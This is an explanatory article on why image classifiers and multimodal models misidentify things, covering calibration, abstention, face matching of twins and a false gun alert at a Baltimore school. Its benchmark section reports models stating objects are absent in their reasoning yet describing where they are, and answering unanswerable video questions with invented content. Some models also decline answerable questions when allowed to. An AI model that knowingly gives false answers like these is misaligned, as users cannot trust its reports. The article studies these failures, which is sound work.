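| Qwen3-VL | 51% | 77% | 80% | 4% | 43% |

GPT-4o made 25 mistakes, 23 of them on polecats. It recognised only five polecats, though its overall score looks respectable. EVA-02 recognised most of the polecats but missed 26 of the 65 ferrets, probably because ImageNet's training pictures of "polecats" include ferrets.

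The overall score depends on how common each species is in the test. GPT-4o beat EVA-02 by about four points on these pictures, but on a test of only polecats and ferrets, in equal numbers, the same success rates for each species would give GPT-4o 59% and EVA-02 71%.

An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 mushrooms are deadly death caps and the rest are edible. An app that names every edible mushroom correctly but mistakes every death cap for an edible species is 99% accurate. An app that recognises every death cap but confuses 50 of the edible mushrooms with other edible species is far safer, although it is only 95% accurate.

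### Apps for snakes, plants and mushrooms

*Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, a review of apps about snakebites, includes a small trial of snake identification on 24 photographs. One app, AI.Nature, returned no result for any of them. Another, Snake ID, gave these answers:

| Answer | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2 |
| Wrong venomous species | 7 |
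| Wrongly identified as non-venomous | 10 |
| No snake detected | 5 |

The ten false all-clears are the most serious errors, because they could lead someone not to go to hospital after a bite. Because the test used so few photographs, the app's true accuracy could be as high as about 27%, which is still far too low to rely on. One app in the review advertised an accuracy of more than 100%, so developers' figures can't replace a trial.

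Plant apps have also done badly on dangerous species. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* cites an earlier test by Otter and colleagues in which Plant Net identified eight of 17 toxic plants and Plant Snap identified one. In the paper's own tests, no app consistently identified foxglove or enchanter's nightshade. The apps may have improved since.

*Automatic Fungi Recognition* lists four mushroom identification apps that were available in 2021. Three had over a million downloads each, and all four had ratings of 4.2 or 4.3 out of 5. These ratings are poor evidence of accuracy, because most users never find out whether the app named their mushroom correctly. The apps also cover a limited number of species. One recognises only 210, so it cannot correctly name any other mushroom.

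### Objects that are not in the picture

Some of the difficulty with everyday objects comes from the category names. All the validation pictures in ImageNet's "canoe" category show kayaks, which have no category of their own. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, classified 48% of them correctly when the category was named "canoe" and 100% after Kisel and colleagues renamed it "kayak" in 2024.

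Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested whether multimodal language models report objects that merely resemble something in the picture. They took 258 everyday photographs and had a model, Qwen3.5-Plus, pick two objects for each. One is clearly visible, such as a newspaper. The other is absent but looks similar, such as a magazine. The test asks four questions about each photograph:

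- whether the visible object is in the picture (the right answer is yes)
- whether the look-alike is in the picture (the right answer is no)
- a question that presupposes an unrelated absent object, such as whether the television is in the upper or lower half
- the same kind of question about the look-alike, such as whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half.

An answer to a question with a false premise counts as correct if it states that the object is absent or otherwise avoids accepting the premise. The table gives each model's accuracy. The last column gives accuracy with step-by-step reasoning on the question that presupposes the look-alike, for the five models that the researchers also tested this way.

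| Model | Visible object | Look-alike | Unrelated object presupposed | Look-alike presupposed | Look-alike presupposed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% | 94% | 75% | 37% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97% | 83% | 83% | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98% | 74% | 88% | 58% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 81% | 81% | 58% | 40% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 94% | 82% | 86% | 51% | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 98% | 76% | 86% | 47% | – |
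| Seed-2.0-Mini | 98% | 79% | 77% | 45% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 67% | 60% | 28% | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95% | 76% | 44% | 19% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97% | 63% | 19% | 2% | – |
| Average | 97.4% | 77.8% | 72.8% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

If look-alikes and false premises caused mistakes independently, a model's accuracy on the two combined would be the product of its accuracies on each alone. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 75%, which matches the predicted 0.80 × 0.94. LLaMA-4-Scout scored 51%, below the predicted 71%. Most of the models scored lower than predicted, so a false premise usually causes more mistakes when something in the picture seems to support it.

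Reasoning made this worse. For the five models that used it, average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 40.2% on questions that presupposed the look-alike was there, though it rose slightly, from 79% to 81%, on questions that asked directly whether it was there. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' mistakes on the presupposing questions, the same model had correctly answered the direct question about the same object. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the picture contained no licence plate but that it had to answer the question, then placed the plate to the right of a street sign. More reasoning brought no steady improvement in the two Seed models, which have adjustable reasoning levels.

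Wrong labels cannot explain these results, because a manual check confirmed that 113 of 114 look-alikes were absent. A second language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, graded the answers and agreed with a human on 95.5% of a sample of 200. The grading is less clear-cut for Seed-2.0-Lite, which often corrected the object's name but still gave a position. When GPT-5.4-mini regraded the answers more strictly, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on presupposed look-alikes fell from 69% to 54%, while the ten-model average fell by only one point.

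Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Someone who asks where the magazine is may have used the wrong word for the newspaper, so "in the lower half" still helps them find it. People are also open to suggestion. Wang and colleagues cite 1975 research by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who found that questions presupposing an absent object made people more likely to report later that they had seen it. The direct question about the look-alike is a better measure of recognition, and the models got it wrong 22% of the time.

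All ten models belong to the Qwen, Seed, Gemma or LLaMA families. Wang and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the results may not hold for those. Qwen3.5-Plus may have had an advantage, because it chose the pairs of objects and so had already told them apart once.

### Faces of twins

Face recognition can be seen as a fine-grained task with one category per person. One-to-one matching compares two pictures, such as a traveller's face and a passport photograph, to decide whether they show the same person. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, much like CLIP's embeddings, and the program reports a match if the similarity between the two lists reaches a threshold. One-to-many matching compares a face with every picture in a collection, called a gallery.

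The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly labels a match. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the program reject more pairs of pictures of the same person.

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured this rate for twins in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2022). They used 5,938 pictures of 698 pairs of twins, from a twins festival and from immigration records. The table shows the results of five highly accurate algorithms on the festival pictures.

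| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3–16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | over 99% |

Algorithms that did better on ordinary faces were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. A few algorithms rarely matched identical twins to each other, but they also failed to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the score required for a match would not solve the problem, because identical twins score almost as high as two pictures of one person.

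Some of the pictures may have contained enough detail to tell the twins apart. The festival portraits typically had about 800 pixels between the eyes, and Hanaoka and colleagues mention a method patented in 2004 that could distinguish twins by skin texture with 120. Many neural networks work on smaller or heavily compressed pictures to save time, which removes such detail. The immigration pictures typically had only 42 pixels between the eyes even in the originals.

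*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, June 2026), still lists twins as an exception to the technology's high accuracy. Given a profile picture of Grother, recent algorithms can find his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. Twins, triplets and other multiples make up about 3% of US births, so the exception affects many people. Grother suggests that humans may do better than algorithms on twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough, because people can look for a small feature, such as a mole, that appears in only one picture.

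### How false matches grow with the gallery

A one-to-many search has as many chances to go wrong as there are people in the gallery. If the person in the picture isn't among the N people in the gallery, then

probability of a false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

In Grother's example, a casino compares its visitors with a gallery of 500 known cheats, using a program with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being falsely matched, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches. The table extends the example to larger galleries.

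| People in the gallery | Probability per visitor | Visitors falsely matched per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,300 |

Operators usually raise the threshold as the gallery grows, but they then miss more of the people they are looking for. Some algorithms don't follow the formula, and their rate of false matches stays roughly constant whatever the size of the gallery.

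The formula also treats every pair of different people as equally likely to match, but look-alikes match more often. If a visitor's identical twin is in the gallery, a false match is almost certain, even if the gallery is small. People of the same sex, age group and region also tend to look more alike than strangers in general. At the same threshold, an algorithm from 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. With 500 people from the visitor's own group in the gallery, the formula gives a 3% chance of a false match for the men and 99.9% for the women. Some of this difference may be avoidable, since Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

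Poor pictures have a similar effect, because comparing very small faces can produce high similarity scores for strangers. Investigators often use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates. The program then returns a list even if the right person isn't in the gallery, like a classifier with no label for "none of these". In that case a person has to reject every candidate, and failures to do so have contributed to wrongful arrests.

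### Answering "a viper"

A classifier that can't tell two species apart could name the group they share. If its confidence is 0.55 in "horned viper" and 0.40 in "sidewinder", its confidence in "viper" should be at least 0.95, since both snakes are vipers. This requires a list of which labels belong together, but no retraining. The weasel expert similarly named only the genus when the species was unclear.

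In 2024, Kisel and colleagues suggested a single category for polecats and ferrets. All 31 of EVA-02's mistakes on the 159 weasel pictures, and 23 of GPT-4o's 25, were on these two animals. If the models confused these two only with each other, merging the categories would raise EVA-02's accuracy from 81% to 100% and GPT-4o's from 84% to 99%. These are upper limits, since some of the wrong answers may have named other animals. The gain would be smaller for man-made objects, where Peychev and colleagues found that fine-grained confusions make up at most half of a model's mistakes.

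The snake app shows the limits of this remedy. If it had to say only whether a snake was venomous, it would have been right on 9 of the 24 photographs instead of 2, but it would still have called ten venomous snakes harmless. A coarser answer helps only if the group it names includes the species that the classifier confuses, and the members of that group should also call for the same action. A hiker who is told that a snake is a viper knows to keep away, but someone collecting mushrooms for dinner learns little from being told that one is an *Amanita*, because that genus includes both edible species and the death cap.

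A classifier can also offer a shortlist. According to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, the plant app Flora Incognita suggests several species if its confidence in the best one is between 0.2 and 0.7, and none if it is below 0.2. A shortlist gives more information than the name of a group, but the user has to choose from it. The study counted only the top suggestion, on the assumption that field workers would be poorly equipped to pick a lower one. With faces, a shortlist naming both twins could help a detective, but it can't be used to unlock a phone for only one of them.

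A program could score 100% by answering "animal" for all 159 weasel-family pictures, so a fair test has to give more credit for specific answers. Suppose the correct species earns 1 point and the correct group earns 0.8. For the snake above, "horned viper" would earn 0.55 points on average and "viper" 0.76, so the program should answer "viper". If the correct group earned only 0.5 points, "viper" would average 0.48, and the program should answer "horned viper" instead. This calculation works only if the program is calibrated.

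## Measurements of confidence, and what declining to answer gains

To check whether a classifier is calibrated, researchers sort its answers by confidence and count how many are right.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the answers into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

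If a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 72 of them are right, the gap is |0.72 − 0.90| = 0.18. If it also gives 300 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 189 (63%) are right, the gap for those answers is 0.03. The ECE is then 100/400 × 0.18 + 300/400 × 0.03 = 0.0675, which many papers would write as 6.75%.

Because accuracy is an average within each bin, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Here is an invented bin in which every answer has a confidence of 0.9:

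| Pictures | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 880 | 92.6% | −0.03 |
| Look-alikes | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

This bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the classifier is 90% confident about the look-alikes and wrong about most of them. The rarer look-alikes are in the test set, the less underconfidence on ordinary pictures is needed to cancel out the overconfidence on look-alikes. A low ECE on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a classifier's confidence is reliable on toys and costumes, and errors on those need to be counted separately.

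Wrong labels also distort the measurement because they change the accuracy in each bin but not the confidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains. If someone replaced 10% of a test set's labels at random, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 90% confidence would score about 81% and look overconfident by nine percentage points. ImageNet's wrong labels are not random, so they affect models unequally. Judging by how the corrections changed accuracy, GPT-5.4 would look about five percentage points more overconfident on the original labels than it is, while EVA-02's average gap between confidence and accuracy would hardly change.

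### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was systematically overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s.

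Guo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the cross-entropy penalty. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, the cross-entropy on test pictures got worse while the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it labeled more pictures correctly. They also found that larger networks and weaker limits on the size of the weights both went with higher calibration error, but they did not claim to have proved the cause.

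Their remedy, temperature scaling, takes one line of code. It divides every score by the same constant T before the softmax, with T chosen to fit a set of labelled pictures that the network did not train on. The network gave the person in the bear costume scores of 6, 2 and 1, and a confidence of 0.98 in "brown bear". With T = 2, the scores become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops to 0.82. The label stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest.

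| Benchmark | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 200 bird species | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 196 car models | ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% |

More flexible corrections did no better on most of these benchmarks, and one that fits a whole matrix of numbers raised the ECE on birds to 21%. But because T is a single constant, a value that lowers the costume's confidence to 0.82 does the same to a real bear with the same scores. Nearly all the pictures used to choose T are also ordinary ones.

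By 2021, the trend towards worse calibration seemed to have ended. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate, notably Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. The amount of training data did not explain the differences in calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet design had the same ECE, 0.0185, whether it was first trained on 1.3 million pictures or 300 million.

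Newer classifiers are often underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that ConvNeXt, a recent network, had an ImageNet accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. For an older Vision Transformer with an accuracy of 81.8%, it reduced the ECE from 0.038 to 0.021. So it is no longer safe to assume that an image classifier is overconfident on average, though an underconfident one can still assign very high confidence to a particular wrong answer.

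Image-text models can be fairly well calibrated without any adjustment. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model averaged 74.3% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43% across ten benchmarks it had not trained on. The ECE ranged from 1.6% on everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images.

### When the pictures change

Confidence usually falls less than accuracy when pictures become harder or less familiar. This widens the gap between them for an overconfident classifier, but can close it for an underconfident one. Hekler and colleagues found that expected calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet for three recent networks, but 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older networks.

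Temperature scaling can then make calibration worse. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on familiar pictures. On harder pictures, its accuracy might be 0.70 and its confidence 0.69, which nearly match by luck. Raising its confidence to fit the familiar pictures may lift its confidence on the harder ones to 0.79, which is 0.09 too high. Something like this happened to a small model from the EVA family, which also includes EVA-02. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily degraded pictures. For ConvNeXt, scaling improved calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, the set of pictures that two ResNet-50s had misclassified.

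In other cases the correction has no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and fitted the temperature on clear images. On heavily clouded images, one model's ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that keep classifiers better calibrated when the pictures change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including camera-trap pictures and several kinds of medical scan, and tested them on pictures from other places, machines or groups of people. Classifiers built on large pretrained models such as CLIP were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Averaging the answers of several models also improved calibration. For a single model, the best fix was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the set used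 for choosing the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary pictures.

That last method often made calibration worse on familiar pictures, as did training penalties that discourage high confidence. Both in effect lower confidence in advance to offset overconfidence on harder pictures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many unfamiliar pictures the classifier will be given, which its developers seldom know.

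### Which number is a multimodal model's confidence?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats token probabilities, stated confidence, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing as signs of how confident a language model is. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

Token probabilities must be combined before they can serve as a confidence score for a whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36, and every further token lowers it, so long answers would look doubtful whatever they contain. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. This can still be far too high. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a token confidence of about 0.999 on practically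 every answer in a set of 2,000 questions about photographs, but was right on only 55.6% of them. Erol's scoring was crude because it only looked for matching text, but no plausible correction would bring 55.6% near 99.9%.

Users see stated confidence, and it is the only kind available if a company does not release token probabilities. Studies of text-only models disagree about which measure of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites three. One favours stated confidence, another favours token probabilities on less common questions, and the third favours asking repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. The paper found that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are identical. Small decisions also matter, such as how to handle a missing answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection*, which compared stated confidence with token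 probabilities in multimodal models and found that they often diverge, entered a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever a model failed to state one.

ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users find the mistakes. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

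Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured the AUROC of confidence scores for four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each model and each of three sets of questions about pictures, they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers and computed confidence in seven ways, from token probabilities to small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations. On unaltered pictures, the typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83. At 0.8, the wrong answer receives higher confidence in a fifth of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The paper's other experiments use engineered images, which can reverse the ranking without changing the wording of the answers.

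### Training a model to state its confidence

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that one number is too few for a multimodal model, because it may misread the picture or read it correctly and then reason badly. They trained models to describe the picture, reason about it, and give a separate confidence for each step. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

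With 0.9 for vision and 0.3 for reasoning, this gives 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.60, so one weak step lowers the result.

The training rewarded right answers and penalised the squared difference between confidence and correctness. For the visual part, nobody had labelled which descriptions were accurate, so the researchers combined two substitute measures. The first was how much the model's word probabilities changed when they hid 80% of the picture. A large change suggests that the description depended on the picture. The second was how sharply the probabilities favoured particular words.

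| Average over 13 benchmarks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Before training, the stated confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. The best competing methods, trained on the same data, reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.17, so the separate scores seem to help.

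However, the headline reduction in ECE is mainly a result about mathematics with pictures, since most of the 13 benchmarks consist of mathematics and puzzles. On A-OKVQA, which asks questions about everyday photographs, there was little miscalibration to remove. The smaller model's ECE went from 0.022 before training to 0.017 after, and the larger model's went from 0.057 to 0.059. The ranking improved but remained mediocre, with the smaller model's AUROC rising from 0.58 to 0.70.

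Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether the same models' stated confidence depends on what they have just written. They replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one and compared the confidence. The confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original 4-billion-parameter model, and in 82–90% of cases after VL-Calibration.

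They also blocked the model's access to all of its written reasoning, which should lower its confidence if the confidence came from that reasoning. Confidence fell slightly on average in the original models (by 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1) and rose slightly in the calibrated ones. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the calibrated 4B model's answers, but its confidence did not systematically drop after them.

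The calibrated confidence still has some value, because an AUROC of 0.76 means it carries information about which answers are wrong, wherever that information comes from. The model could see the picture in these experiments, so ignoring a false description may sometimes have been sensible. But Yang and colleagues suggest that models may learn how often they are right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the specific answer. Such a model would be confident about a look-alike, which seems easy but has an unexpected answer.

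### Accepting fewer answers

A classifier can abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of pictures it still labels. In this invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 pictures and gets 110 wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong among those answered | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 0 |
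| 0.50 | 920 | 60 | 6.5% | 30 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 110 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 296 |

The first step withholds more mistakes (50) than right answers (30). Raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 withholds another 200 answers to catch 14 more mistakes.

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost:

decline if confidence < 1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

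If a manual check costs €2 and a wrong label €10, the confidence threshold for skipping the check is 0.8. Because it is miscalibrated, the classifier that was right on 72 of 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9 would send out all 100 unchecked. Its errors would cost an average of 0.28 × €10 = €2.80 per answer, more than the €2 for a check.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured the trade-off between answering fewer pictures and making fewer mistakes, using a ResNet-18 that got 7.08% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong. Gogulapati used 1,000 separate labelled pictures to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with 95% confidence. The program then answered 84.82% of the test pictures and got 2.05% of those wrong, or about 170. It declined about 1,520 pictures, of which it would have mislabelled about 530 and labelled the other 990 or so correctly.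 These results come from one training run, and the 5% limit holds only if future pictures resemble the ones used to choose the threshold.

Gogulapati also tried to catch the remaining mistakes by measuring how far a picture's features were from the average for its predicted category. This distance was worse at identifying mistakes than confidence was (an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.92), and combining the two was also worse than using confidence alone. His distance measure was deliberately simple, so better ones may work better.

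With a perfect ranking, the program could have declined all 708 mistakes and still answered 92.92% of the pictures. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), inherently ambiguous pictures, flaws in the classifier, and confidence scores that rank answers in the wrong order can all contribute to the gap. Temperature scaling does little to fix the ranking. With two labels, it cannot change the order of the pictures at all, so the costume that scored 0.98 stays near the top.

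### Models that could decline but don't

A multimodal language model can decline to answer in plain words, without a threshold. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether 16 models do this when a video doesn't contain the answer. It used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome, and the other has a single change that makes the question unanswerable, such as a wall that hides a collision or a cut before the dice settle. Some pairs instead reuse the same video with an unanswerable question.

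The score has to penalise models that never decline as well as models that always do:

score = accuracy on answerable videos × (share of unanswerable ones declined − share of answerable ones declined)

A negative result counts as zero. The table compares a plain prompt with one with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. The scores are averages over four sets of videos, so they differ slightly from the values the formula gives when applied to the other columns.

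| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | plain | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 |
| | with permission | 65% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | plain | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.199 |
| | with permission | 72% | 83% | 4.2% | 0.564 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | plain | 70% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.064 |
| | with permission | 71% | 57% | 1.4% | 0.400 |
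| Gemma 4 E4B | plain | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 |
| | with permission | 46% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.215 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with the plain prompt, at 0.292. Adding one instruction nearly tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but also led it to refuse a few questions it could have answered. With the same instruction, the small Gemma model declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

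Much of the models' lack of caution therefore seems to be a habit of answering. Pramono and colleagues found further evidence for this in Qwen3-VL-8B. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, yet the model often answered anyway. When models answered an unanswerable question, 87–99% of sampled answers described things that were not in the video.

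The videos are computer-drawn physics puzzles, and most of them plainly lack the crucial evidence. A convincing bear costume is a harder case, because the picture seems to contain everything needed to answer "bear".

### Unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones

Detectors of unfamiliar objects put open-set recognition into practice. They score each picture and decline those that look too unlike the listed categories. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the two usual measures of their performance. One is AUROC, here the probability that a familiar object gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. The other is how many unfamiliar objects pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar ones.

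The second is less favorable. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists results for CLIP with ImageNet's categories as the familiar ones. A method that uses CLIP's caption scores without further training had an average AUROC of 0.91, but 43% of the unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar. A fine-tuned version that relied on ordinary softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, and 75% passed.

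A simple model shows why, and what happens as the unfamiliar objects become more similar to the familiar ones. In this model, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow two bell curves of equal width, and only the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, varies.

| Distance between centres | AUROC | Unfamiliar objects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
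| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% |

The two results for CLIP fit this pattern closely. They come from test pictures of scenes, textures and wildlife, most of which look little like the objects in ImageNet. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, distinguishes these "far" cases from "near" ones, which share visual features with the listed categories and which it describes as more challenging. The near cases belong in the lower rows of the bell-curve model.

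Hein and colleagues had the same difficulty: training with noise lowered confidence on house numbers but hardly at all on everyday objects. Researchers now have test sets of unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, including SSB-hard and NINCO. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses both for ImageNet. *ICONIC-444* (2026) grades unfamiliar objects by how much they differ from the familiar categories, which in one task are 12 varieties of wheat.

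Detectors do better when they have examples of the kind of look-alike they will encounter, as Cohen and colleagues' program did with toys and statues. A general detector has no such examples, and a good bear costume differs from a real bear in far fewer features than a kitchen does.

### Who handles the declined pictures

Abstention can reduce the work of labeling pictures, even though people must still label the ones the classifier declines. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a program that looks for animals in camera-trap pictures and passes 1% of them to people. At about 109,000 pictures a month, people would review roughly 1,000, which the paper estimates would take three hours instead of 302.

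The saving is real but overstated. The 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds for every picture, while the paper itself allows only one second for an easy one. With one second for each easy picture and ten for each of the others, people could review everything in about 33 hours, so the program reduces the work about elevenfold rather than a hundredfold.

The declined pictures were much harder for the program, which was right on 57.7% of them and 97.8% of the rest. But it declined so few that it sent only about 550 of its roughly 3,800 mistakes on the test pictures for review, or about one in seven.

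Whether people improve the result depends on how well they label the declined pictures in particular. In the invented example with a threshold of 0.80, the classifier would have mislabelled 90 of the 200 pictures it declined. A reviewer who mislabels 40 of those 200 brings the total from 110 mistakes to 60. A reviewer who does no better than the classifier adds cost without reducing mistakes. In the camera-trap study, people were wrong on about 11% of all pictures, mostly ones with animals, and the program had learned to send people mostly empty pictures. It helps that people and models tend to fail on different pictures, as they did on ImageNet.

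There are also alternatives to human review. A phone app can prompt the user for a second photograph from another angle, or a slower model can reclassify the image. Sometimes no label is needed, since someone with a snakebite should go to hospital whether or not an app can identify the snake. Human review is hardest to defend when the reviewer has only seconds to decide and sees only the same picture, as with a gun alert from a school camera.

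## Errors recorded in deployed systems

Most of what outsiders know about mistakes in deployed systems comes from news stories, court papers, videos and occasional official investigations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, organizes such reports by incident. Unlike benchmarks, these reports can show that an error happens outside the laboratory and what people did next. But they can't provide an error rate, because nobody reports the umbrellas that a security camera correctly ignores or the guns that neither the software nor anyone else notices. Editors also prefer unusual errors, so a snack mistaken for a gun is more likely to make the news than a broom mistaken for one.

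### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

The best-documented case is a false gun alert in Baltimore County, Maryland, because a state inspector general investigated it and the students later sued. The alert came from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software searches footage from a school's existing cameras for visible guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the procedure. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's staff review the images and forward anything that still looks like a gun to the school district, whose safety staff decide whether to call the police.

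On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and three other students waited for a ride home after football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025).

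| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert reaches the district |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

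*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the lawsuit's account of what followed. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, arrived in at least six cars. They ordered the four boys onto their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert," referring to the school's AI surveillance system.

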